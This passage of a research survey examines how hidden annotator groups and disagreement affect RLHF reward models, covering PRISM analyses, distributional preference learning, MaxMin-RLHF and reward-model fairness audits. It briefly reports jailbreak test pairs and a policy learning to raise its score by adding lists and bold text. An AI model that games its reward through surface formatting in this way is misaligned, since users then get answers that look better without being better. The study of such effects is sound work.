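Wu (2026) is more sceptical in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty participants chose between two AI responses at a time and then explained their choices. On some trials, Wu showed them the response they had rejected and said it was the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and some praised the rejected response for qualities specific to it. But they could no longer see the two responses side by side, so missing a swap doesn't mean they would choose differently if asked again. Participants' choices also matched the existing labels in HH-RLHF only 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%. That figure compares different people's choices, so it can't separate noise from stable disagreement.

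Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels record no preference, while others record one that people form on the spot from whatever stands out. Using PRISM and a dataset of harm ratings, they found that inconsistent annotators lean in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority's judgement of harm on 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing annotators at random would also reverse some close votes, but if the most inconsistent annotators share a bias, their errors will not average out, and these annotators could look like a group with its own values.

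None of these studies measures both kinds of disagreement on the same preference pairs, so we can't yet use the repeat-label calculation from the previous section to find what share of disagreement is persistent.

### Stable tastes in PRISM

Researchers can also find stable preferences by looking for patterns across many comparisons. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 PRISM ratings by 1,396 people. They compared responses to the same prompt and estimated how strongly each participant's ratings depended on 12 features of the text, such as length, headings and refusal language. They then separated differences that persisted across a person's conversations from those that did not.

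Participants differed stably on five of the 12 features after correction for multiple tests. They differed most on length. The average participant rated a response 0.23 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation of extra length, and this effect varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.17. If the effect is normally distributed, about 9% of people prefer the shorter response when everything else is equal. A reward model that learned the average preference would misrank responses for them whenever length was the deciding factor.

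For most features, tastes varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people. Differences in prompts explain some of the variation between conversations. For example, length affected preferences more when the prompt was long or the topic was controversial. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for such effects, the stable differences between people in their taste for length remained almost unchanged. However, the evidence for these differences depends on the statistical model, and a method with fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm them.

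It is also much easier to find that people differ than to find out what one person wants. When the researchers split each participant's conversations in half and estimated tastes from each half, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average. Simulations showed that a correlation this low is expected with about six conversations per person, even if the stable differences are real. Personal information therefore added very little to predictions. A model that ignored identity ordered 65.8% of unseen pairs correctly, and the most useful personal information (comments on other conversations) raised this by 0.13 percentage points. Using a better model that still ignored identity raised it by 1.11 points.

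In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues saw a similar result when people judged the output of trained models. Participants' first choice was a model tuned to their own PRISM ratings in 31.8% of trials and a model tuned to everyone's pooled ratings in 28.5%. The difference was of borderline statistical significance.

### Do demographics explain the differences?

Researchers disagree about how much preferences differ between demographic groups. Some studies find reliable differences. The largest of these is *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), in which Petrova, Gordon and Blindow of Prolific collected conversations from 23,404 people in the US and UK, in 22 demographic groups, and compared 28 models. Preferences differed more by age than by any other recorded characteristic, and a model's rank could change substantially from one age group to another.

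In PRISM, one model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and another ranked seven places lower in Asia. These shifts are harder to interpret because random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings of the top ten models. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) found that one regional group in PRISM seemed to prefer concise answers and another more detailed ones. These findings came from only 30 and 80 pairs, chosen because the group had favoured or rejected a particular model, so the apparent preferences could just reflect that model's style.

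By contrast, two studies that tried to predict individual judgements found no clear benefit from demographic data. When Chen and colleagues added demographics and experience with AI to their model of PRISM, accuracy on unseen pairs fell by 0.55 points. This suggests that the model had learned chance patterns, because any real link was too weak to estimate from about 1,300 people. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) trained language models to predict how individuals rate subjective texts. Adding gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve the predictions, while training on a person's own earlier ratings helped by a relatively large margin.

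*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) provides less direct evidence. It found that language models' labels favoured one demographic group over another only slightly, with probabilities between 0.46 and 0.55. Two groups could disagree with each other and still match a model's labels equally often, so these probabilities are weak evidence of how far apart the groups are.

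The two sides measure different things, and both can be right. Suppose 60% of older people and 50% of younger people prefer the longer of two responses. With 1,000 people in each group, the gap is about 4.5 standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance, and it could easily change which of two closely matched models ranks higher. But age explains only 1% of the variance in people's choices. Someone who always guesses "longer" will be right 55% of the time, and knowing each person's age would not improve that accuracy.

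The prediction studies matter more for finding the people a reward model serves badly. If 9% of people in every age group prefer short answers, a model that favours long ones will look equally accurate for every age group, so a developer who checks accuracy only by age will miss the problem. Grouping people by their repeated choices would reveal it, given enough labels per person.

People's requests may be an easier way to learn their preferences. In PRISM, participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight later. The relative importance they assigned to broad qualities such as creativity or safety did not predict this.

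Demographic groups are still worth checking, especially on topics where developers have a specific reason to expect the groups to disagree. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking people's beliefs and demographics to how toxic they find a message. A small average gap between groups can also matter to a developer who has promised to serve everyone equally well. But hidden stratification could still be present even if accuracy were equal across demographic groups.

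### Limits of these records

Annotators choose to do this work, so even a sample that matches the census on age, gender and ethnicity may differ from the public in other ways. PRISM leans towards white, Western and educated people, and all its participants speak English. Community Alignment covers more languages, but its annotators are paid labellers trained for the task, and the training may have made their judgements more alike.

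PRISM also has few labels per person. *Drift* (2025) reports a maximum of 50 usable examples per person and describes this as too few to build a reliable individual reward model. The small gains from personalisation could therefore mean that people want similar things, or only that 50 examples are not enough to learn what each person wants. Community Alignment's median of 67 comparisons per person should help show which explanation is right.

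Because PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, a difference between two groups may come from what they asked. Kirk and colleagues found that 11% of the links they tested between identity and topic were significant at the 1% level, about ten times as many as expected by chance. Older people, for instance, asked more often about elections and travel. Still, most clusters of similar prompts came from a mixed set of people. In one cluster, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists in nearly the same words, but they did not all rate the same responses.

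The shared prompts in Community Alignment avoid that problem, but Zhang and colleagues had a language model write most of the opening responses so that they would express different values, which makes conflicts between annotators easier to find. The same people would probably disagree less often about the more uniform responses that developers usually collect. The dataset is therefore more useful for studying what divides people than for estimating how often a typical preference dataset contains such conflicts.

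## Experiments that hide known groups from the reward model

Annotator records show that people differ, but not how those differences affect a reward model. To test this, researchers take preference data with known groups, withhold the group labels, train one reward model on all the data, and test it on each group separately. The more careful experiments also train a separate model on each group. If that model does well on a group where the pooled model does badly, the group's preferences were learnable and pooling caused the failure.

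These experiments show that hidden groups can make a reward model fail badly for some people while its average accuracy barely changes. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the researchers usually chose groups that disagree more sharply than most annotators do.

### Helpful and harmless labels in one model

Siththaranjan and colleagues used HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B into three reward models, one on the helpfulness labels, one on the harmlessness labels, and one on both, without marking which criterion each label used.

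At first, the pooled model could infer the objective from the prompt, because most prompts in the helpfulness part were ordinary requests and most in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. To hide the objective, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective. Even when GPT-3.5 used the same objective as the original annotator, the two agreed only 63% of the time, so the relabelling probably added noise as well as conflict between the objectives.

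The main test used jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The researchers collected 187 pairs of responses to such prompts, with one safe and one harmful response in each. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the harmful response higher. The researchers also measured the reward model's accuracy on held-out helpfulness comparisons.

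| Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model preferred the harmful response in 47 of the 187 pairs, compared with seven for the model trained on harmlessness alone. A developer who checked only helpfulness would have seen accuracy fall by about four points. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute the failures to the Borda count, since a harmful answer is usually more "helpful" than a refusal and so wins many comparisons on helpfulness.

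Two details affect how to interpret the 25.1%. The pooled model trained on each comparison once, while the others trained on theirs twice. This kept the total amount of training equal but gave the pooled model about half as much training on each kind of label. Jailbreak prompts also set helpfulness against harmlessness by design, so the figure describes the cases where the objectives conflict most.

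### A spread of scores for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. In the mean-and-variance version, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and treats the response's value as a draw from a normal distribution. When an annotator prefers response $a$ to response $b$, the loss is

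$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that a draw for $a$ exceeds a draw for $b$. If $a$ has a one-point higher mean and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that $a$ wins 92% of the time. With standard deviations of 2, the prediction drops to 64%. A categorical version doesn't assume a bell curve. It spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores and computes the chance that $a$ draws the higher one, counting ties as half.

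Detecting a spread in a response's score takes comparisons with many other responses. In the artificial data, responses whose value depends on a hidden coin toss win about half their comparisons, whether the opponent is weak or strong. No single score fits that record, because a score high enough to match strong opponents would imply beating weak ones nearly every time. A wide spread does fit, and the trained models gave these responses wide spreads.

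To measure the effect of hidden context on a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues compute the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma(a)^2]}$$

The remainder, $1-r^2$, is the share they attribute to hidden context.

| Training labels | $r^2$, mean-and-variance | $r^2$, categorical |
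|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions give the lowest $r^2$ for the pooled data, as they should. But the categorical version gives 0.53 for harmlessness labels alone, and the mean-and-variance version gives the same value for the pooled data, so no fixed value of $r^2$ can be used to identify a hidden group. A developer would need a similar dataset with a single known objective for comparison, and may not have one if the groups are unrecorded.

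The measure also can't separate persistent disagreement from noise. Its loss has one term for each anonymous comparison, and Shirali and colleagues proved that such methods cannot recover how much people's utilities vary. Careless annotators widen the spread much as conflicting objectives do. The original mean-and-variance design did poorly on real split votes. Zhang and colleagues had more success on them with categorical models trained on annotators' full five-point ratings, which contain more information than the choice alone.

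### Scoring by the low end of the range

Siththaranjan and colleagues used the range of scores to rank responses cautiously, by the 1% quantile, the value a response's score falls below only 1% of the time. For a normal distribution, this is $\mu - 2.33\sigma$. Suppose a harmful response has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while a refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful response ranks higher by mean, but the refusal ranks higher by 1% quantile, at −0.66 against −1.33. The researchers saw this pattern with a prompt asking for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign.

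| Model trained on both kinds of label | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, ranked by 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both new models did worse than the standard one when the ranking used only their means, so learning a spread helped only when the ranking used it. With 187 pairs, each jailbreak rate has a standard error of about three points, so the differences of five to seven points from the standard model could be due to chance. The categorical model's fall to 13.4% is harder to attribute to chance.

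Scoring by a low quantile favours responses that nobody strongly dislikes, which on jailbreak prompts are the safe ones. But in the student-aid example, it would work against the minority. The grant information's low quantile is its value to the high-income users, who slightly prefer something else, so it still ranks below the alternative.

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, compared other methods on the same task. Their own method keeps a varied set of reward models by repeatedly selecting those that rank different combinations of comparisons correctly. Averaging the set's scores gave a jailbreak rate of 17.6% and a helpfulness accuracy of 66.1%, while using the tenth percentile gave 15.0% and 65.7%. For an older Bayesian method that also produces many reward models, using a low percentile reduced the jailbreak rate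 only from 28.3% to 27.8% and lowered helpfulness accuracy from 67.5% to 50.4%. A low percentile evidently helps only when the spread of scores reflects the real conflict.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also point out that distributional preference learning doesn't record who disagrees from one response to the next. Suppose one group likes responses A and C and dislikes B, while an equally large group feels the opposite. All three responses get the same spread of scores, so the model can't distinguish giving A and then B, which pleases each group once, from giving A and then C, which pleases the same group twice. This matters only when judging a series of responses.

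### What happens as a minority shrinks

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators and varied the groups' sizes. One group preferred answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other preferred answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. The researchers trained a single reward model on each mixture and tested it on each group separately. The last column of the table weights the two accuracies by group size, as an ordinary test set with the same mixture would.

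| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

This is hidden stratification in a reward model. Between the first row and the last, minority accuracy falls by 28 points while the weighted average rises slightly. Chakraborty and colleagues report total accuracy as the unweighted mean of the two groups, which falls to 56.8% and reveals the problem. A developer who didn't know the groups could not calculate that mean.

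Most of the drop in accuracy for the minority had occurred by the 2:1 ratio. The minority still supplied a third of the annotators at that ratio, but the model's accuracy for them was already slightly below chance. It fell about another seven points between 2:1 and 10:1. Each group had only ten simulated test users, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the first drop is large.

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the mismatch. The choice rates in pooled data are averages of the groups' rates, weighted by size. If 20% of people always choose a response and the rest never do, the pooled rate is 20%, which is 80 points from what the smaller group wants and 20 points from what the larger group wants. Assume that a response's score is a weighted sum of its features, with weights $\phi^*$ for the pooled data and $\phi_u^*$ for group $u$. Then

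$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

where $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the data and $D$ is a limit on the size of the features. With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between their choice probabilities. With more, it measures how much further group $u$ is from some reference group than any other group is. The bound grows as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive.

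They use this to derive a lower bound on the group's loss when one policy serves everyone, compared with a policy made for that group alone. The published bound is proportional to $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$, but the last step of the derivation leaves out a square. The correct factor is $\epsilon^2(1-\eta_u)^2$, which is smaller but still positive.

They call the theorem an impossibility result for single-reward RLHF, but the limit applies to any single policy, including the one their own method produces. If two groups have different ideal policies, no one policy can be ideal for both, however many reward models were used to train it.

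### The max-min remedy

MaxMin-RLHF trains one reward model $r_u$ for each group and then looks for the policy that does best for whichever group currently gets the lowest reward:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

At each step, the algorithm finds the group the current policy serves worst and updates the policy in that group's favour. It resembles group DRO but acts on the policy instead of the reward model. When nobody has recorded the groups, expectation-maximisation sorts the annotators by their choices, so the data must show which choices came from the same person. In a test with school-level and PhD-level answers, it sorted every simulated user correctly within four rounds.

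Chakraborty and colleagues first tried the method on film reviews written by GPT-2, a small language model. Four-fifths of the simulated annotators preferred positive reviews and the rest preferred short ones. A policy trained with a single reward model wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was a favourable case because neither group cared about the trait the other preferred, so a short, positive review could satisfy everyone.

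The larger test, with the language model Tulu2-7B, used three pairs of opposed groups: school-level and PhD-level answers, concise and detailed answers, and friendly and unfriendly ones. GPT-4 compared each trained policy's answers with those of the starting model. With single-reward training, the average win rate for the minority groups fell from 52.9% when the groups were equal in size to 45.4% when the ratio was 10:1. Max-min training achieved 57.2%, but its reward models were trained on equal groups, so the fair comparison is with 52.9%. Each test used only 50 prompts, which gives a single win rate a standard error of about seven points, so a four-point advantage is weak evidence even when averaged over three tests.

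The objective also depends on which group counts as worst off, which preference pairs can't settle because they reveal no common zero point.

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with different proportions and found that the minority had to supply about 20% of the data before max-min training brought it close to parity with the majority. Each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons, and the bound on its error shrinks roughly with the square root of their number. Max-min training therefore works least well for the smallest groups, which are also the ones that pooling hurts most. Mukherjee and colleagues propose learning features from everyone's data and only the final weights from each group's, which helps if the groups have something in common.

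### Three groups of simulated raters

In the ICLR workshop paper *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) report a similar failure on a much smaller scale. They simulated 60 raters in three groups, which preferred concise, detailed and technical answers respectively. Raters followed their group's preference 80–85% of the time and made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. The reward model was a logistic regression on numerical summaries of the text. The alternative method sorted raters into three clusters and trained a separate model for each.

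| Group | One shared model | A model per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| First | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Second | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Third | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Overall | 46.9% | 67.9% |

Each group in Gopinadh and colleagues' experiment had 20 raters, so none was a majority, and the experiment can't support their conclusion that the majority's preferences dominated the minorities'. The shared model's overall accuracy is also below chance. A model that predicted the majority choice on every pair would be right at least half the time, so this one had failed to learn even the pooled preferences.

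The limited features are a likely reason. The raters differed largely in how long an answer they wanted, and the researchers gave length to the clustering step but not directly to the reward model. The clustering also uses the responses each rater preferred, which is information the shared model lacks. The experiment suggests that separate models can help when groups conflict, but it adds little to the evidence that a large group's preferences override a small group's.

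### How under 1% of the data can change everyone's scores

A small group can also have too much influence. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed every pair that contained bold text or lists from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset labelled by GPT-4. They then added a few pairs in which the two responses were the same except that the preferred one used bold text or a list. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 similar pairs for each format and counted how often the formatted response scored higher. An unbiased model should score it higher about half the time.

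| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Each row combines two sets of models, one trained with added bold text and the other with added lists. In either case, 0.7% is at most a few hundred pairs.

The group in the format experiment supplied less than 1% of the data, yet it had more effect than the minority in Chakraborty and colleagues' MaxMin-RLHF experiment, which supplied 9%. Most comparisons in the MaxMin-RLHF experiment went against the minority's preference. In the format experiment, no other comparisons involved bold text or lists, so none went against the added ones, and rewarding the format was the only way to tell the added responses apart. A group's influence on a feature depends on its share of the comparisons that involve the feature, which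 can be far larger than its share of the dataset.

Policy training then strengthened the bias. When Zhang and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3-8B with these reward models, the resulting policies used more bold text and lists than before. The effect was stronger when the policy kept generating new responses for the reward model to score than when it learned from one fixed batch. Adding a list is easier than improving an answer, so a policy that keeps generating new responses soon learns to raise its score by adding lists.

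Once the researchers knew which format to look for, they could remove most of the bias. A reward model trained on the unfiltered data preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. They trained another model with two scores, one for quality and one for the effect of format, which reduced these figures to 50.5% and 53.0% with little change in accuracy on a standard benchmark. Deleting the formatted responses instead removed 57% of the pairs, and accuracy fell.

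Similar biases arise without anyone planting them. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a reward model trained on a public preference dataset learned to rely on surface cues that predicted the chosen response in that data. The paper's remedy is to estimate how each training pair affects performance on separate tests and reweight the pairs accordingly.

### How planted groups differ from real ones

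How much damage these experiments can find depends largely on how often the groups disagree. Suppose a hidden minority makes up 10% of the data and a reward model always predicts the majority's preference. If the groups disagree on every pair, the model ranks every pair against the minority's preference, so its accuracy is zero for the minority and 90% overall. If they disagree on one pair in ten, its accuracy is 90% for the minority and 99% overall.

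Researchers have mostly planted groups closer to the first case. Few real annotators want every answer to be unfriendly, or so technical that only a specialist could follow it. The planted groups are also unusually uniform, because every member follows the same instruction. In PRISM, people's preferences about answer length varied by degree, and most people leaned the same way. Such people are harder to sort into groups, so the perfect clustering in MaxMin-RLHF is weak evidence that the method would work well on them.

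Hiding the group completely also affects the results. Real datasets often contain clues to the group, such as the prompts in the original HH-RLHF data, though clues about the task are more common than clues about the person.

A more realistic experiment could use Community Alignment, which has at least ten annotators for some prompts. Researchers could group annotators using half of each person's choices, train a reward model without the annotator codes, and measure its accuracy for each group on the other half. The groups' sizes and how much they conflict would come from the annotators, although the dataset's deliberately varied responses would make disagreement more common than usual.

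## Audits of public reward models and how to measure the worst-served group

Anyone can download dozens of reward models, usually without learning whose preferences they were trained on. Researchers can still audit these models by testing them on groups they choose. Audits have found gaps of a few points between most demographic groups, and larger gaps between languages and between kinds of request. However, small samples inflate some of these gaps, and several audits described as fairness tests don't measure accuracy.

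### Noise in the worst group

For preference pairs, worst-group accuracy is

$$\min_g\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g} \mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i,y_{c,i}) > r(x_i,y_{r,i})\big]$$

where $n_g$ is the number of test pairs from group $g$, and the bracket counts as 1 when the model scores the chosen response higher and 0 otherwise. Taking the lowest of several estimates selects for bad luck as well as bad performance.

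Suppose a model is exactly 70% accurate for each of 20 groups, so no group is worse served than any other. The table shows what an auditor should expect to measure.

| Pairs per group | Standard error for one group | Lowest accuracy | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.5 points | 58% | 24 points |
| 500 | 2.0 points | 66% | 8 points |
| 5,000 | 0.6 points | 69% | 2 points |

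The gap between the best and worst groups is even less reliable than the lowest accuracy, because chance inflates the highest accuracy as well as lowering the lowest. The gap also grows with the number of groups. If all groups were equally well served and each had 50 pairs, the gap would average about 7 points with two groups and 24 points with 20. So an attribute with many categories, such as religion, will tend to look more unequal than one with few, such as gender.

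A confidence interval gives some protection. A result of 58% on 50 pairs has a 95% interval from about 44% to 72%, which includes the true 70%. Since the auditor picked the lowest of 20 results, the interval should be wider, about 21 points on each side. The auditor can also use half of each group's pairs to find the lowest-scoring group, then measure that group's accuracy on the other half. In the example, that group would score about 53% on the first 25 pairs and, on average, 70% on the other 25.

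Many audits have too little data to detect real deficits. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a model is 60% accurate for a group instead of 70%, an auditor needs about 170 pairs from that group if they named it in advance, or about 320 per group if they are checking 20 groups. These figures assume independent pairs. When each person supplies many pairs, the data contain less information than the same number of independent pairs, and the auditor should calculate the confidence interval by resampling people.

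### The group's own ceiling

Low accuracy can also mean that a group's members disagree with each other. If 75% of a group prefers one response in a pair, no model can exceed 75% accuracy on that pair, because its ranking can match only the 75% or the 25%. Two randomly chosen members agree only 62.5% of the time ($0.75^2 + 0.25^2$), so a model can agree with members more often than they agree with each other.

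An auditor can estimate the ceiling from pairs that several members have judged. If two members agree at an average rate $A$, the highest accuracy any model could reach, $C$, satisfies

$$A \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

For a given level of agreement, the ceiling is highest when every pair splits the group in the same proportion and lowest when the group is unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest. With 62.5% agreement, the ceiling could be anywhere from 62.5% to 75%, so the auditor needs enough labels per pair to see how the splits vary.

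Which group counts as worst served can depend on each group's ceiling, the highest accuracy any model could reach for that group. Suppose a model is 68% accurate for a group whose ceiling is 70%, and 74% accurate for another whose ceiling is 95%. The first group is worst served as measured by worst-group accuracy, but a perfect model would raise its accuracy by only 2 points, compared with 21 for the second.

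A reward model's maximum accuracy also depends on how much information it has about the user. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), reward models that weren't given a user's profile levelled off at 70–75% accuracy, while a model given the user's actual criteria reached 98–99%. A reward model that scores responses the same way for every user can therefore be near its maximum accuracy and still serve many people poorly.

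### Three things that audits call bias

The most direct audits measure how often a reward model ranks responses as members of a group do. Others compare the scores a model gives to text written by or for a group, such as an answer in a dialect. Still others compare scores for text about a group, such as sentences that repeat or contradict a stereotype.

Only a reward model's accuracy on a group's own judgements can show hidden stratification among annotators. Stereotype tests don't measure this, because a model that handles stereotypes perfectly may be unable to predict how long older users like their answers to be. A model could also agree with older users on every pair and still prefer sentences that stereotype them.

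Average scores for different prompts may also not be comparable, because standard training does not require a reward model to score them on a common scale. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the training loss unchanged.

### Agreement with demographic groups

*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest audit of reward models against people's own judgements. They tested nine reward models on ratings from PRISM, whose participants reported their demographics. They paired the responses each participant had rated and counted how often the model ranked a pair as the participant did. For each of nine demographic attributes, they then subtracted the lowest group's agreement rate from the highest group's.

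| Attribute | Gap, range over the nine models | Models with a gap significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8–16.1 points | 8 |
| English proficiency | 4.2–11.1 points | 4 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5–8.4 points | 9 |
| Location | 2.7–8.1 points | 8 |
| Education | 2.5–6.0 points | 2 |
| Gender | 0.8–5.6 points | 4 |
| Age | 1.0–5.4 points | 8 |

Some large gaps have weaker statistical support than smaller ones. Gaps by English proficiency were mostly larger than gaps by age but were significant half as often. RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-7B had a 10.1-point gap by religion with a p-value of 0.22, so chance could easily have produced it. Eurus-RM-7B had a gap by location of only 5.1 points, but with a p-value below one in a million. The likely reason is that some groups are small. Religion has ten categories, including Sikhism and folk religion, and some probably have few members in a sample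 of 1,500.

The p-values are probably too low as well. The chi-squared test treats every pair as independent, but one participant's ratings of four responses produce six pairs. The strongest results for ethnicity and location, with p-values below $10^{-10}$ for several models, would probably remain significant after a correction, but some of the results for gender might not.

Gaps in agreement between groups are hard to interpret because PRISM participants judged their own conversations. Without shared pairs, an auditor can't calculate the highest agreement a model could reach with each group. Lower agreement with a religious group could mean that the model has learned other people's preferences, that the group's members saw responses that were harder to choose between, or that they rated less consistently.

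Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used survey answers instead of rated responses. In the main test, seven reward models scored every possible answer to 493 Pew Research Center survey questions, for which Yang had answers from 60 US demographic groups. Yang converted each model's scores into percentages that sum to 100 and measured how close they were to each group's answers. This alignment score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

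Overall alignment with people depended mostly on which model was tested. In a similar test on PRISM, alignment with all participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. But the order of groups from best to worst matched tended to be similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the survey data. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education most closely. The order was most consistent for income groups (0.91) and barely consistent for citizenship groups (0.05).

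Converting scores to percentages makes these results hard to interpret. On a question with two answers, a lead of 0.2 points becomes a 55–45 split. Multiplying both scores by ten leaves the answers in the same order but changes the split to 88–12. A model with closely spaced scores will therefore look well aligned with any group whose opinions are evenly divided. This might partly explain why different models rank the groups similarly, since some groups are more evenly divided than others.

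Yang also tried telling the models whom to represent, for example by placing a short description of the person before the question. This had little effect, and most models matched a group better without the description. Information about who is asking apparently helps a reward model only if the model has learned to use it.

### Dialect, academic fields and invented personas

African American Language (AAL) has its own grammar and pronunciation and is rare in preference data. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) compared the accuracy of 17 reward models on 1,843 preference pairs from RewardBench, a standard reward model benchmark, with their accuracy on the same pairs translated into AAL. The study used a set of rules to translate the prompts and both responses, and kept the original labels.

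All 17 models were less accurate on the African American Language (AAL) version. Accuracy fell by four points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. One prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. A model correctly preferred a refusal when the text was in mainstream English, but preferred the response that disclosed the PIN when the text was in AAL. Translation shouldn't change which response is better, so AAL is a prompt group, and a reward model could in principle be equally accurate on both versions.

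Some of the drop may come from the translation. AAL speakers judged the grammar rules at least 91.4% accurate, but in the earlier study that developed the spelling rules, raters gave the resulting text only 3.0 out of 5 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues also compared the scores the models gave to the same content in each dialect. All 17 models scored mainstream English higher than the machine-translated AAL, but on 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly tweets, six significantly favoured mainstream English, nine favoured AAL and two favoured neither. Tweets without a prompt are unlike the text that reward models normally score, so neither test establishes how the models would score natural AAL in a conversation.

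The models also preferred a mainstream reply even when the user's prompt had been translated into AAL. It is unclear whether users would object, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers found an AAL chatbot less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one using standard English. The loss of accuracy is better evidence of a failure than the preference for mainstream replies, because it doesn't depend on which dialect users prefer.

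*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses academic disciplines as the groups. The researchers collected the titles and abstracts of 2,000 papers in each of eight fields from a scientific preprint site. They wrote prompts asking for an abstract for each title, and had eight reward models score the real abstract as the response. If abstracts from every field are equally good, a fair model should give each field the same average score. For every model, however, the averages differed significantly in at least 23 of the 28 possible pairs of fields.

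With 2,000 abstracts per field, the averages have little noise, but they come from different prompts, and standard training doesn't put scores for different prompts on a common scale. A model could score every economics response two points higher than every physics response and still rank the responses within each field correctly. The assumption of equal quality is also doubtful. Fields differ in how long and how technical their abstracts are, and both affect reward model scores.

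Song and colleagues conclude that better reward models are fairer, because the two that ranked highest on RewardBench had the smallest gaps between their highest- and lowest-scoring fields. They measured each gap as a percentage of the model's average score, with absolute values from 10% to 263%. This percentage depends on where the scale starts. If the fields' averages run from 1 to 2 around a mean of 1.5, the gap is 67%, but adding 10 to every score reduces it to 9% without changing any rankings. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, the top model on the benchmark, had a gap of only 12%. But when Song and colleagues compared the differences between fields with the variation within each field, Nemotron's differences were the second largest of the eight models.

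In a separate test, Li and colleagues had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each demographic group might, and compared the reward model scores. Answers written as a non-religious person averaged −6.3, while those written as a Buddhist or a follower of a folk religion averaged −7.2. The questions were the same for every group, so this comparison avoids the problem of different prompts. But it measures how a reward model scores a language model's imitation of a Buddhist, and no Buddhist judged the answers.

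Li and colleagues then used such answers to repair two reward models, with a method called FaRM. It fine-tunes the model to give answers $a_1$ and $a_2$ from different groups the same score, with a penalty for moving far from the original parameters $\theta_0$:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r_\theta(x,a_1)-r_\theta(x,a_2)\big)^2\Big] + \lambda\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$$

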